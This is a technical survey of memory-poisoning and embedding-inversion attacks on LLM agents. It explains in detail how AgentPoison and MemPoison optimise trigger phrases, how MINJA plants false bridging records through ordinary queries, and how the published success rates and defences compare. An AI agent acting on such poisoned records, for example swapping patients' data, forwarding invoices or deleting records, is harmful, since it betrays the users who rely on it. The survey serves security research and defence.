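# Memory poisoning and embedding inversion in LLM agents with retrieval memory

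## How an agent's memory works and who can attack it

A large language model (LLM) carries nothing over from one conversation to the next, so any information it uses about a user or an earlier job must be in its prompt, the text it receives before it answers. An LLM agent is a program that runs an LLM in a loop and lets it use tools, for instance to read email, edit files or browse the web. Agents often work for the same person for months, so developers give them a long-term memory, which is a store outside the model. The agent saves notes on past work there and looks some of them up when a new task arrives.

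In memory poisoning, an attacker causes the agent to keep a record that steers its behaviour in later tasks. In embedding inversion, an attacker obtains the lists of numbers that the agent's memory store uses for searching and reconstructs the private text behind them. Both attacks exploit ordinary steps in handling memory records.

### From a finished task to the next prompt

Take an office assistant that has just dealt with a bill from a print shop. The session ends, and the agent writes a short text to memory, saying that invoices go to the accounts department for approval before payment. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, a benchmark for poisoned memories, describe the routine around such a record as a repeating cycle of retrieving, interacting and writing. Let Mₜ be the content of the memory after session t, xₜ the user's request and τₜ the full course of the session.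 Then

cₜ = ρ(Mₜ₋₁, xₜ) and Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ).

The function ρ picks the stored material cₜ that goes into the prompt with the request. The function U then updates the memory, in ways that vary between systems. Some keep the session's text largely unchanged, while others have an LLM extract single facts or merge the new record with old ones. Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* that if merging condenses a poisoned entry into a general lesson, the entry may get higher priority in later searches and look more authoritative.

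A second model, the encoder, makes the record searchable by turning it into an embedding, a fixed-size list of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. One common type of encoder, which Chen, Xu and Bjerva (2025) used for their inversion attack in *ALGEN*, computes a vector for each token (a word or piece of a word), averages these vectors, and scales the average to length 1.

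The embedding goes into a vector store, a database that finds the stored embeddings nearest to a given one. Chroma is an open-source example. According to Chroma's *Adding Data*, each record needs an identifier plus a text, an embedding, or both. If the developer supplies only the text, Chroma computes the embedding.

Weeks later, the user asks the assistant to handle this month's invoices. In a step called top-k retrieval, the system runs that query through the same encoder, compares the result with the stored embeddings, and returns the k most similar records. The sample program in Chroma's *Getting Started* uses a k of 2. The agent then adds the text of these records to the prompt, where the model reads it together with the request.

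"Most similar" usually means highest cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖).

The dot product a · b multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds the results, and ‖a‖ is the length of a. Vectors that point the same way score 1, and vectors at right angles score 0.

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries, but two are enough to show how an attack on retrieval works. Let the invoice query have the embedding (1, 0). The benign record about the accounts department sits at (0.8, 0.6). An attacker has planted a second record, which gives an outside address for copies of all invoices, at (0.96, 0.28). All three vectors have length 1, so the dot product alone gives the score:

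- benign record: 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.80
- planted record: 1 × 0.96 + 0 × 0.28 = 0.96

Top-1 retrieval returns the planted record, so the model never receives the benign one. With k = 2, the model would receive both and could follow either or both. The calculation does not account for who wrote a record or whether it is true.

For a different query at (0.6, 0.8), however, the scores swap, with 0.96 for the benign record and 0.80 for the planted one. A planted record therefore has to lie close to the queries the attacker cares about, which the attacker usually cannot see in advance. One solution is a trigger, a phrase that causes retrieval of the planted records whenever it appears in a query. The AgentPoison attack searches for such phrases.

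### Memory that the agent loads whole

Many agents also keep files of notes and load them in full into the prompt at the start of every session, without a vector search. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested two agents that load memory differently. HERMES copies its persistent memory into the system prompt (the standing instructions at the head of the prompt) when a session begins. OpenClaw searches its memory only when the model calls a search tool.

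In *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted instructions in several kinds of storage and checked which ones appeared in the prompt of a later session. Instructions in storage that the agent loads by default always reached the prompt, while those that the agent had to retrieve did so about half the time. Across the benchmark, 79.4% of the failures to reach the prompt occurred because the agent never ran a retrieval. The geometry described above therefore matters only when the agent searches its memory, and a planted line in a file that the agent loads whole doesn't need to resemble the query.

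Memories also differ in what they hold. Dash and colleagues divide long-term memory into three types:

- Factual memory holds statements about the user or the surroundings, such as a preference or a company policy.
- Experience memory holds past actions and their outcomes, so that the agent can repeat what worked.
- Procedural memory holds reusable instructions, often called skills, which the agent loads and follows step by step when a matching task comes up.

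Terms for the types of agent memory vary. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), the survey that Dash and colleagues cite for their division, distinguishes factual, experiential and working memory, where working memory holds what the agent needs for the current task. Another common scheme, which *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) traces to cognitive psychology, divides memory into working, episodic, semantic and procedural. The most important distinction for security is between procedural memory and the other types, because a false step in a stored procedure is already part of what the agent sets out to do, whereas a false fact has to influence the model's reasoning before it does harm.

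### Four attackers

What an attack proves depends on what its author was allowed to do. Four levels of access cover the cases.

The most powerful attacker can write to the store directly, as AgentPoison assumes. Dash and colleagues object that this assumption limits how far such results apply to real deployments. Their objection is fair for a private assistant, but less so for a knowledge base that many people contribute to.

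A weaker attacker can only send queries, like any other user, and has to get the agent to produce the harmful record. MINJA, a 2025 attack, works this way. The attack can harm other users only if they share the agent's memory with the attacker.

A third attacker never talks to the agent and only plants content that the agent will read, such as a web page, an email, a shared document or the output of a tool. Dash and colleagues specify that this attacker cannot read or edit the memory, change the system prompt, pose as the user or watch the model's intermediate reasoning, and does not know which model is running. This attacker is the least privileged of the three poisoners and probably the most realistic for a personal assistant, because the assistant has to read what strangers send.

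The last attacker cannot influence the agent but has obtained stored vectors and wants to recover the text behind them. The agent may keep working perfectly. Chen, Xu and Bjerva describe how an attacker might get the vectors. Someone could intercept the traffic between an agent and its database, or an insider could misconfigure the database so that it exposes its contents. They also describe a user who abuses access to a model's API to collect embeddings in bulk and train an inversion model on them.

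### Write, retrieval, behaviour

Poisoning succeeds only if three steps occur in order: the planted content enters memory, a later task brings it back into the prompt, and the model acts on it. The first step is trivial for an attacker with direct access to the store, and the second is automatic when the agent loads its entire memory into the prompt.

Xie and colleagues measured all three in one experiment. They built 486 test cases in online shopping, travel and finance and ran them on five models. In the first session the agent received the adversarial request. The researchers then ended the session, threw away the conversation, kept only the stored state, and opened a new session with a harmless request. On average, 77.4% of the attempts led to a write. Of the written items, 86.3% reached a later prompt, and of those, 64.6% changed what the agent did in the way the attacker wanted. From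 start to finish the attack worked in 41.9% of attempts. (Multiplying the three averages gives 43.2%, because each is an average over different models and scenarios.)

The average hides different weaknesses. In the shopping scenario, GLM-5.1 stored only 37.0% of the planted items, but 93.3% of those were later retrieved and the model acted on every one, so 34.6% of all planted items succeeded. Llama-3.1-8B stored 96.3%, of which 74.4% were retrieved, and it acted on 39.6% of these, for an overall rate of 28.4%. Although the totals are close, a filter on memory writes would help Llama a lot, while GLM-5.1 already rejects most planted items and is weak mainly at the later stage, where it acts on everything it retrieves.

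The attacker's aim made an even bigger difference. Attempts to plant a false fact succeeded end to end in 73.6% of cases, attempts to redirect an action in 35.5%, and attempts to shift the agent's preferences in a choice in only 6.8%. These rates are specific to the attack texts and models that Xie and colleagues used, and would differ with others. The effect of the aim is harder to dismiss, because the three aims ranked in the same order in every scenario.

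Most papers report fewer steps, and they label them inconsistently. "Attack success rate" (ASR) alone has at least three meanings:

| Source | Label | What counts as success | Out of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dash and colleagues | ASR | The planted instruction is in memory | All test cases |
| Dash and colleagues | RSR | The agent's later response follows the instruction | Cases with a successful write |
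| Yang and colleagues | ASR | The agent obeys in the same session in which it reads the planted text | All runs |
| Yang and colleagues | RSR | Planted content is among the fetched records | All later tasks |
| Xie and colleagues | E2E-ASR | The agent acts on the attacker's aim in a later session | All attempts |

RSR stands for "retrieval success rate" in both papers that use it, but for Dash and colleagues it is a measure of behaviour.

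The choice of denominator can change an attack's reported success rate severalfold. In one experiment with Graphiti, a memory system that stores facts as a graph, Yang and colleagues found planted content among the fetched records in 33.43% of later tasks. The agent carried out the attacker's aim in 23.21% of those tasks, or 7.76% of all later tasks. An author could truthfully report either 23.21% or 7.76% as the rate at which the agent misbehaved. For an attack called InjecMEM, Lin and colleagues report a rate of 76.6% when the planted record has been retrieved and 35.6% for retrieval and the intended behaviour together. They warn that the success rates in their own overview of attacks are "not directly comparable", and the same is true of any two rates with different denominators.

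### Poisoning and indirect prompt injection

Indirect prompt injection means placing instructions in content that an agent reads, such as a web page or an email, so that the agent follows them. It overlaps with memory poisoning, and people often treat the two as one problem. Yang and colleagues illustrate the difference with an email that falsely states that the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory may leak one invoice, while an agent with memory may store the statement as a preference and forward every invoice from then on, long after the email has left its prompt.

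The user may not notice a poisoned memory, because the agent still completes the task. In an example from *MemHarmBench* (2026), an imported note contains an instruction to name a firm called Harbor Clearing in future expense summaries, and the agent saves this as a default rule. When the user asks for a routine summary in a later session, the agent produces one that is complete but names Harbor Clearing as the recipient instead of Northstar Travel.

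Dash and colleagues call memory poisoning fundamentally different from prompt injection. Xie and colleagues sort the terms more usefully, using "indirect injection" for the route by which an attack arrives and "memory poisoning" for what it corrupts. An attack can be both, like the invoice email, or only one. MINJA poisons memory through ordinary queries, with no planted document, while many injections do their damage within one session and leave no record in memory. Dash and colleagues do have a strong point about the form of the planted text. Some of their attacks contain no instruction, only a false statement that reads like company policy, so a detector that looks for commands has little to find.

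### When vectors leak without their text

Poisoning works on both the text of a record and its embedding, which most stores keep together. An intruder who copies such a store can read the text directly, so inversion matters only when the vectors leak without the text.

Some systems deliberately store embeddings without the original text. Chroma lets developers add embeddings alone, with identifiers that point to documents kept elsewhere. The company behind the AI code editor Cursor described a similar arrangement for its index of customers' code in *Codebase Indexing*, a reply on its user forum. The company said its server embedded each piece of code, stored the embedding with line numbers and a file path, and did not keep the code after the request finished. The index is a search aid rather than a memory of past tasks, but it raises the same privacy question of whether discarding the text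 protects it.

When the developer Simon Willison read about Cursor's design, he thought of vec2text, a 2023 method that recovers texts from their embeddings. Willison (2025) quoted Cursor's security documentation, in which the company conceded that reversal is possible in some cases and that an intruder in the vector database could learn things about the code. Cursor argued that an attack on its index would still be "somewhat difficult" because the known attacks needed access to the encoder and worked on short strings in large vectors. Its argument depends on these two conditions, both of which researchers can test.

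## How AgentPoison makes a trigger phrase retrieve planted records

AgentPoison followed earlier attacks on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system looks up passages in a document collection and gives them to an LLM with the user's question. In *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024), the attacker chooses a question and a wrong answer to it, such as "Who heads OpenAI?" and "Tim Cook". To succeed, a planted passage must be among the k passages that the search returns, and it must lead the model to the wrong answer.

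Zou and colleagues joined two pieces of text, one to get the passage retrieved and one to change the answer. They had GPT-4 write about 30 words supporting the false claim, tested whether a model given only that text would answer wrongly, and tried again if it didn't. This took one to three attempts on average. They then put the question itself at the front, because that text matches the question exactly and so raises the passage's similarity to it. This version requires no knowledge of the encoder. An attacker who has the encoder's parameters can also adjust the opening words to raise the similarity score further.

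The attack planted five passages per target question in collections of 2.7 to 8.8 million passages. With PaLM 2 as the answering model, the simple version produced the attacker's answer for 97%, 99% and 91% of the target questions from three datasets, summarised as 90% in the abstract. Passages that met only one condition mostly failed. On the Natural Questions dataset, the search always returned a planted copy of the bare question, but this changed only 3% of the answers. The search never returned strings optimised only to force an answer.

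These rates come from a setting that favours the attacker, because the system fetched five passages and the attacker had planted five. When Zou and colleagues fetched 50 instead, success on the HotpotQA dataset fell from 99% to 41%. The simple version succeeded in 72%, 58% and 52% of cases against an agent that searches repeatedly while it reasons. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, object that the attack works only if planted passages outnumber those that support the correct answer. They checked 50 questions and found that for most of them, fewer than three of the top five passages were relevant, so five planted ones easily outnumber them. Their own attack plants a single passage, which describes the correct answer as outdated.

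A PoisonedRAG attacker must also know the question in advance. The exact wording matters little (paraphrased questions still got the wrong answer 87% of the time on Natural Questions), but each planted passage targets only one question. An agent's user may ask for anything, so an attacker would prefer records that work for any request.

### A separate region for triggered queries

Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) designed AgentPoison to make a trigger phrase retrieve planted records. The attacker can add a few records to the agent's memory and can see the encoder's parameters. Each record pairs a past query with its solution, and the agent searches by the query. The attacker inserts the trigger into some ordinary queries and pairs them with solutions that contain the harmful action. If a later query contains the trigger, the agent is meant to retrieve these records and imitate them. Without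 the trigger, it is meant to work as usual.

The trigger therefore has to move any query, whatever its topic, to a part of the embedding space where only planted records lie. Chen and colleagues turn this into a search for the phrase x that minimises

L_uni(x) + λ · L_cpt(x), subject to L_tar(x) ≤ η_tar and L_coh(x) ≤ η_coh.

Each L is a loss, a number that gets lower as the trigger does better in one respect. The constant λ sets the weight of the second loss, and the two η values are thresholds.

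The uniqueness loss, L_uni, rewards distance from normal queries. The attacker groups the embeddings of benign queries into N clusters and notes their centres c₁ to c_N. Let Q be a sample of ordinary queries, E the encoder, and q ⊕ x the query q with the trigger inserted. Then

L_uni(x) = −(1 / (N·|Q|)) Σₙ Σ_q ‖E(q ⊕ x) − cₙ‖.

This loss is the negative of the average distance to the cluster centres, so a lower loss means a greater distance. In two dimensions, let the benign centres be (1, 0) and (0, 1). An ordinary query at (0.71, 0.71) is about 0.77 from each centre, so its loss is −0.77. If the trigger moves the query to (−0.71, −0.71), the distance to each centre grows to about 1.85 and the loss falls to −1.85.

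Distance from normal queries isn't enough, because a trigger could scatter different queries in different directions. The compactness loss measures how far the triggered queries lie from their own average Ē(x):

L_cpt(x) = (1 / |Q|) Σ_q ‖E(q ⊕ x) − Ē(x)‖.

Suppose the trigger moves one query to (−0.6, −0.8) and another to (−0.8, −0.6). Their average is (−0.7, −0.7), and each lies only 0.14 from it. If the attacker has planted the first and a victim sends the second, the cosine similarity between them is 0.96, while benign records at the two centres score −0.8 and −0.6. The planted record wins easily. For the ordinary query at (0.71, 0.71), the planted record scores −0.99 and comes last, so users who never type the trigger see no change. (Chen and colleagues' formal definition of retrieval selects the keys with the "minimum" cosine similarity, where the method needs the maximum.)

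The other two losses act as constraints. The target loss is the negative of the average probability that the agent's LLM outputs the harmful action a once it has the triggered query and the fetched records R in its prompt:

L_tar(x) = −(1 / |Q|) Σ_q p(a | q ⊕ x, R).

If a closed model does not reveal probabilities, the attacker can run the agent on samples and count how often the action appears. Chen and colleagues list the threshold η_tar as 0.8. They presumably mean an average probability of at least 0.8, since any negative number is below 0.8.

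The coherence loss keeps the triggered query readable. GPT-2, a small older language model, estimates how probable each token is after the ones before it. For a triggered query with tokens t₁ to t_T,

L_coh(x) = −(1 / T) Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁).

A string of random symbols gets a high loss, and a phrase that fits the sentence gets a low one.

### Searching for the phrase

A trigger consists of whole tokens, so the attacker can't adjust it by small amounts the way one trains a neural network. AgentPoison replaces one token at a time and keeps several candidate phrases in play, a method called beam search:

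1. An LLM writes a few short phrases related to the agent's task. These are the first candidates.
2. For each candidate, the program computes the uniqueness and compactness losses and picks one token at random. From the gradient of the losses it estimates how much each word in the vocabulary would help in that position, without testing them all, and keeps the 500 most promising.
3. It draws 100 of these at random, favouring replacements with a low coherence loss. It then discards any that neither meet the target threshold nor improve on the target loss of the previous round. (Early on, almost no candidate meets the threshold, so requiring it from the start would leave nothing to work with.)
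4. It computes the combined loss for the remaining phrases, keeps the best as the new candidates, and repeats from step 2 until the loss stops falling.

In step 2, the attacker uses the encoder's parameters to search for a trigger phrase. The search trains no model and produces only this short phrase. The phrase for the driving agent reads like slightly ungrammatical safety advice, and the one for the medical agent is a pair of unrelated words.

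The attacker also has to decide what the planted solutions contain. For two of the agents, Chen and colleagues replaced the correct solution with a harmful one. For the driving agent, they used real experiences in which stopping had been the right decision, and added only the trigger. The LLM then falsely associates the phrase with braking, but a reviewer who checks the stored actions would find no mistakes.

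### What AgentPoison achieved

Chen and colleagues tested three agents, each with GPT-3.5 and with Llama 3, and with two types of encoder.

| Agent | Task | Records in memory | Planted | Share planted | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-Driver | Plans a car's movements | 23,000 driving experiences | 20 | 0.09% | 6 tokens |
| ReAct-StrategyQA | Answers multi-step questions | 10,000 Wikipedia passages | 4 | 0.04% | 5 tokens |
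| EHRAgent | Works on patient records | 700 past tasks | 2 | 0.29% | 2 tokens |

The claimed poisoning rate of under 0.1% holds for two of the three agents. EHRAgent normally starts with only four stored examples, but nearly every attack worked on a memory that small, so the researchers enlarged it to make the test harder.

They report three success rates:

- ASR-r, retrieval success, is the share of triggered queries for which every fetched record is a planted one. This is strict, and deliberately so, because some agents pick the most relevant of the fetched records and some voting defences compare them.
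- ASR-a is the share of queries for which the agent outputs the target action, counting only those with successful retrieval. The target actions are a sudden stop, a fixed remark about the trigger in the question-answering agent's reasoning, and a proposal to delete a patient's data.
- ASR-t is the share of all triggered queries that end in the final harm. For the car, this is a planned path that deviates too far from the correct one over the next three seconds. For the question-answering agent it is a wrong or unhelpful answer, and for the medical agent a database deletion command.

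The abstract reports an average attack success rate of over 80% on each agent. That matches the retrieval average of 81.2%, but the averages for the target action and the final harm are 59.4% and 62.6%. Even for retrieval, the claim does not hold for every agent, since the question-answering agent ranged from 58.4% to 66.7%.

The 62.6% may also overstate the attack's effect, because a wrong answer counts as final harm and the question-answering agent got between a third and just over half of its questions wrong without any attack. With Llama 3 and one encoder, the rate was 72.3% under attack, but the agent failed on 52.5% of questions without it. Two of the results for EHRAgent are hard to reconcile with the definitions. Llama 3 output the target action in only 7.7% of the cases with successful retrieval, yet 68.9% of all triggered queries reportedly ended in a deletion. The retrieval rates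 are more reliable, and for EHRAgent they were above 96% in all four combinations of model and encoder.

Chen and colleagues compared AgentPoison with four other ways of choosing a trigger. GCG and AutoDAN come from research on jailbreaks, prompts that make a model ignore its safety training. BadChain plants faulty reasoning examples, and the corpus poisoning attack (CPA) optimises texts so that searches return them for many queries. For the driving agent with GPT-3.5 and an encoder trained by comparing matching and non-matching texts, AgentPoison reached 80.0% retrieval, against 57.6% for AutoDAN, the best of the others. Its lead in final harm was much smaller, 56.8% against 53.6%. In one EHRAgent test, CPA caused more harm than AgentPoison, 72.1% against 65.6%. AgentPoison has a clearer advantage in how little it affects other users' queries. In the driving test, it reduced accuracy on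 queries without the trigger only from 91.6% to 91.1%, while CPA reduced it to 86.8%.

The researchers then removed one loss at a time, using GPT-3.5. Removing the uniqueness loss reduced retrieval the most, from 80.0% to 57.4% for the driving agent and from 65.5% to 25.5% for the question-answering agent. Without the compactness loss, retrieval was 63.0% and 38.6%. Removing the target loss unexpectedly raised the final harm on EHRAgent from 58.3% to 83.6%. Removing the coherence loss slightly improved retrieval for the driving and question-answering agents but made the triggers more conspicuous.

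The attack also needs few records. With a four-token trigger and a single planted record, the retrieval success rate still averaged 62.0%. Under the strict definition, one planted record can succeed only when the agent fetches just one record, so the 62.0% must come from that setting or from a looser count. With 32 planted records, a one-token trigger achieved 79.0%.

### Other encoders, filters and rephrased queries

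An attacker often won't know which encoder the victim uses. Chen and colleagues optimised triggers on each of five open encoders, then tested them on the other four and on OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, which outsiders can use only through its API. The triggers generally transferred, and transferred best between encoders with similar training. They suggest that a phrase semantically unusual for one encoder is likely to be unusual for others that learned from similar text. If so, keeping the encoder's parameters secret offers limited protection.

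The AgentPoison paper also tests two defences that act on the user's query. The first, a perplexity filter, rejects text that a language model finds improbable. For the driving agent, it reduced the rate of final harm from 56.8% to 47.2%, whereas the rate for GCG's garbled triggers fell to 4.6%. The second defence has an LLM rephrase the whole query before the search to try to break up the trigger. Attacks still ended in harm 50.0% of the time for the driving agent and 62.0% for the question-answering agent. But the question-answering agent retrieved planted records more often with rephrasing (94.4%) than without any defence (65.5%). A defence shouldn't make retrieval easier, so the two tests probably differed in some setting, and that agent's result is weak evidence that rephrasing fails.

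On EHRAgent, rephrasing cut retrieval from 98.9% to 34.0% and final harm from 58.3% to 17.0%. This result appears in the appendix, not in the main comparison of defences. Rephrasing probably worked well here because the trigger is two unrelated words, which give the rephrasing model no overall meaning to preserve, as a piece of safety advice would.

Dash and colleagues criticised the attack for assuming that the attacker can write to the agent's memory. Chen and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that an outside company may host the memory, or that the agent may draw on a source anyone can edit, such as Wikipedia.

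The second objection is that the trigger must appear in the victim's query, and every success rate above was measured on queries where the researchers had added it. A nurse looking up a patient has no reason to type two unrelated words. An attacker might get the phrase into the query through a document the agent is handling, but someone who can do that could often insert a plain instruction instead. The trigger is stealthier than an instruction because it contains no command for a filter to detect.

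The results also date from 2024 and use GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, which are several generations old, so the rates for actions and harm are poor evidence about current models. Retrieval of the planted records depends on the encoder, so a better LLM doesn't by itself prevent it, but a memory system that alters records before storing them can.

### Memories that rewrite what they store

AgentPoison relies on the store keeping the planted text word for word. Many newer memory systems have an LLM pick out the important facts and rephrase them before storing them. *MemPoison* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how this affects the attack on three such systems, A-Mem, LangMem and Mem0, and on a plain store that keeps everything. It adapted AgentPoison for an attacker who could only talk to the agent. Each agent had 2,000 benign records and one planted record.

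The adapted AgentPoison changed the agent's answer for 43% to 72% of triggered queries on the plain store, but for only 0% to 2% on Mem0 and LangMem. Wang and colleagues identified three causes. The LLM that extracts facts may drop the trigger, which looks like noise next to the false claim. It may save the trigger and the claim as separate records, so that a triggered query retrieves only the trigger. Or it may reword the trigger, so that the stored version no longer matches the query. Even though 79% of attempts on the medical agent with LangMem left both the trigger and the claim in memory, no triggered query returned the planted record as its top result. MINJA, which also plants records through conversation, reached at most 26% on the three selective systems.

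MemPoison, their own attack, has a countermeasure for each failure. GPT-4 first writes a sentence in which the trigger and the false claim depend on each other, for instance by making the trigger the name of a place where the claim supposedly applies. An extractor that wants to keep the claim then has to keep the name with it. This also explains the form of the trigger, which the attack optimises to look like the name of a person, place or organisation, because LLMs tend to copy names exactly when they rewrite a text. A separate model that recognises names supplies the measure:

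L_ent(x) = −(1 / B) Σᵢ (1 / |x|) Σₜ log p(token t is part of a name | sentence i).

Here B is the number of sample sentences, |x| is the number of tokens in the trigger, and the inner sum runs over those tokens. The loss is low when the model classifies the whole trigger as a name with high confidence in every sentence.

MemPoison's two retrieval losses closely resemble AgentPoison's first two. One pulls triggered texts together by penalising their squared distances from their average. The other pushes them away from the benign cluster centres, but only up to a margin δ, with a penalty of max(0, δ − distance) for each centre. If δ were 1 in the earlier example, the penalty would be 0.23 for the ordinary query at distance 0.77 and zero for the triggered one at 1.85. AgentPoison's uniqueness loss would keep pushing the triggered query outwards, whereas MemPoison's loss stops once the text is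 far enough away, leaving the search to optimise its other objectives.

The search reverses the order of AgentPoison's steps. At each position in the trigger, it first lists the tokens that would make the phrase look most like a name, then picks the one with the best retrieval losses. The attacker runs the search on their own encoder and needs no access to the victim's.

The table gives the share of all triggered queries where the agent's answer followed the planted claim, for a personal, a medical and a financial agent, in that order.

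| Memory | AgentPoison, adapted | MemPoison |
|---|---|---|
| Plain store | 72%, 51%, 43% | 99%, 94%, 92% |
| A-Mem | 31%, 8%, 6% | 89%, 90%, 90% |
| LangMem | 2%, 0%, 0% | 83%, 77%, 79% |
| Mem0 | 2%, 0%, 0% | 95%, 94%, 91% |

The sentence linking the trigger to the claim matters most. When the same trigger was placed beside the claim without it, Mem0 still stored both in about half of the attempts, but success fell to zero for all three agents. Removing the loss for names reduced success in the medical agent from 94% to 36%. Three-token triggers worked best, because a single token was not distinctive enough and Mem0 tended to paraphrase or compress longer triggers.

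The defences that Chen and colleagues had tried on queries worked better against AgentPoison when Wang and colleagues applied them to memory. A perplexity filter on new records stopped AgentPoison completely at its two strictest settings. MemPoison still succeeded 40% of the time at the strictest setting, where the agent's accuracy on ordinary queries fell to 71%. Paraphrasing both new records and queries also reduced AgentPoison's success rate to zero, while MemPoison's stayed between 77% and 89%.

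Transfer to unfamiliar encoders varied more and was weakest when the victim used an encoder based on MPNet. Wang and colleagues relate this to how evenly an encoder spreads its embeddings. Encoders that place all texts in a narrow cone, so that even random pairs look similar, tended to be easier targets. Wang and colleagues did not test systems that combine embeddings with keyword search, but they expect transfer to be weaker there.

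MemPoison removes the need for write access, but the victim's query must still contain the trigger. Wang and colleagues suggest that the attacker could hide the trigger in a web page or email that the user asks the agent to summarise, or choose a name that the victim is likely to use anyway. The second idea is more plausible for a name than for AgentPoison's odd phrases, but it conflicts with the optimisation, which picks tokens for their position in the embedding space rather than their familiarity.

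Newer models remained vulnerable when they only answered questions and a separate component wrote the memory. GPT-5.4 followed the planted claim in 85% of triggered queries and Claude Opus 4.6 in 88%. Results differed in Hermes, an open-source agent whose main model also decides what to remember. The attacker presented a harmful medical recommendation as the user's own preference. GPT-4o followed it in 96% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 71%, but Claude Opus 4.6 stored it in only 20% of attempts and followed it in 12%. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower rates to safety training, which seems to protect better when a model decides what to save than when it reads saved records. However, the recommendation was openly harmful, and a model might not reject a false but harmless-looking fact as often. The experiment also tested the write more than the trigger, because Hermes loads its persistent memory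 whole and the planted record presumably reached the prompt whether or not the query contained the phrase.

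## How MINJA plants records through ordinary queries

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents MINJA, short for Memory INJection Attack. It is designed for the query-only attacker described in the first section, who shares the agent's memory with the victim. The attacker picks a term that the victim will type anyway, such as a patient's number, so MINJA doesn't need the special phrase that AgentPoison and MemPoison require in the victim's query.

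### A false note about a patient

The patient example uses EHRAgent, the agent for patient records that Chen and colleagues also attacked. For each question, the agent writes notes on where to find the data, then writes and runs code that fetches it. It stores the question, notes and code as one memory record. As before, the agent searches its memory by question, and the model imitates the records it retrieves.

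Suppose the attacker wants anyone who asks about patient A to receive patient B's data. Dong and colleagues call A the victim term and B the target term. A record that pairs a question about A with code that looks up B would do the job, except that nothing in it explains the jump from one patient to the other. The attack therefore adds bridging steps, which in this example are a single note at the start of the reasoning, saying that A's data is now stored under B. The finished record has the form

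(a_v, [b, R_t]),

where a_v is an ordinary question about the victim, b is the bridging note, and R_t is the reasoning that would correctly answer the same question about the target. The note doesn't refer to any particular question, so it works equally well whether a clinician later asks about A's weight or A's prescriptions.

The attacker can't write this record, so the agent has to write it. To bring this about, the attacker adds an indication prompt to the question, a few linked statements claiming that A's records have moved to B and that the agent should use B instead. The agent accepts the claim, repeats it in its notes and writes code for B. At this point, however, the stored question still contains the false claim, which looks suspicious and makes it less similar to anything a clinician would ask. Progressive shortening removes the claim in stages:

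1. The attacker asks for A's first recorded weight and attaches the full indication prompt. The agent stores the question with the bridging note and the code for B.
2. The attacker repeats the question without the last part of the indication prompt. The record from step 1 is now a very close match, so the agent retrieves it and imitates its reasoning, although the new query gives it less reason to.
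3. The attacker keeps cutting until only the question about A's weight is left. The agent still begins with the bridging note and looks up B.

The last record contains a question that any clinician might ask about patient A, with reasoning that leads to patient B. When a nurse later asks something else about A, the agent is likely to retrieve one or more such records and fetch B's data. The false note remains in plain text in the reasoning, but someone who reads only the stored questions will find nothing wrong.

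### Results on three agents

Dong and colleagues attacked three agents: EHRAgent, which they ran on two databases of hospital records, MIMIC-III and eICU; RAP, which shops in a simulated online store called Webshop; and a question-answering agent of their own, tested on multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark. The attacker tried to swap patients on MIMIC-III, swap drugs on eICU, and replace the product a customer wanted with another on Webshop. On MMLU, the attacker tried to make the agent move its answer four letters forward in the alphabet whenever a certain word appeared in the question.

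The researchers ran nine experiments for each combination of agent, model and dataset, each with a different victim and target. The attacker sent progressively shorter versions of each of 15 questions (10 on MMLU), which the researchers mixed at random with 50 benign queries (30 on MMLU). They then asked the agent 30 new questions (10 on MMLU) containing the victim term.

The MINJA paper's "injection success rate" measures write success, the share of the attacker's questions for which the agent produced the intended reasoning. Its "attack success rate" measures behavioural success as a share of all test questions about the victim, whether or not a malicious record was written or retrieved. The last column gives the change in accuracy on questions that don't mention the victim.

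| Agent and model | Data | Write success | Behavioural success | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EHRAgent, GPT-4 | MIMIC-III | 95.6% | 57.0% | −0.7 |
| EHRAgent, GPT-4 | eICU | 98.5% | 90.0% | 0.0 |
| RAP, GPT-4 | Webshop | 96.3% | 77.4% | −1.5 |
| RAP, GPT-4o | Webshop | 99.3% | 98.9% | −0.7 |
| Question answering, GPT-4 | MMLU | 100.0% | 68.9% | −10.0 |
| Question answering, GPT-4o | MMLU | 100.0% | 68.9% | −10.0 |

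The average success rate is 98.2% for writing records and 76.8% for changing the agent's behaviour. The writing rate hardly varied, but the behaviour rate ranged from 30% to 100% across victim-target pairs. Repeating some of the tests with the same pair changed the results little, so most of the spread comes from the choice of pair.

Using a more capable model did not protect the agent. GPT-4o followed the planted records more often than GPT-4 on Webshop, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 followed them in over 90% of cases on MMLU. This may be because the attack works through examples, and a model that learns well from examples may also copy bad ones more readily.

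I would trust the MMLU results least. The questions have four options, A to D, so moving the answer four letters forward produces an option that doesn't exist, which a user would notice at once. The accuracy losses are also identical for GPT-4 and GPT-4o in all nine experiments. This looks more like a copying error, though it could be chance because each experiment had only ten test questions. Dong and colleagues attribute the accuracy loss to the small number of benign examples in the prompt, about 3.2 out of five. When the agent retrieved eight records, the loss shrank to 4.4 points.

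Progressive shortening affected the final result less than its place in the design suggests. On three eICU pairs, removing it reduced write success from 93.3% to 75.6%, but behavioural success only from 87.8% to 82.2%. It might matter more on MIMIC-III, where benign records compete more closely with planted ones.

### Competition from legitimate records

Dong and colleagues varied the number of benign queries while keeping the attack the same, using three pairs per dataset. EHRAgent ran on GPT-4 and RAP on GPT-4o.

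| Benign queries | MIMIC-III, write success | MIMIC-III, behavioural success | eICU, behavioural success | Webshop, behavioural success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 100.0% | 68.9% | 95.6% | 98.9% |
| 50 | 100.0% | 61.1% | 87.8% | 97.8% |
| 75 | 93.3% | 44.4% | 82.2% | 96.7% |
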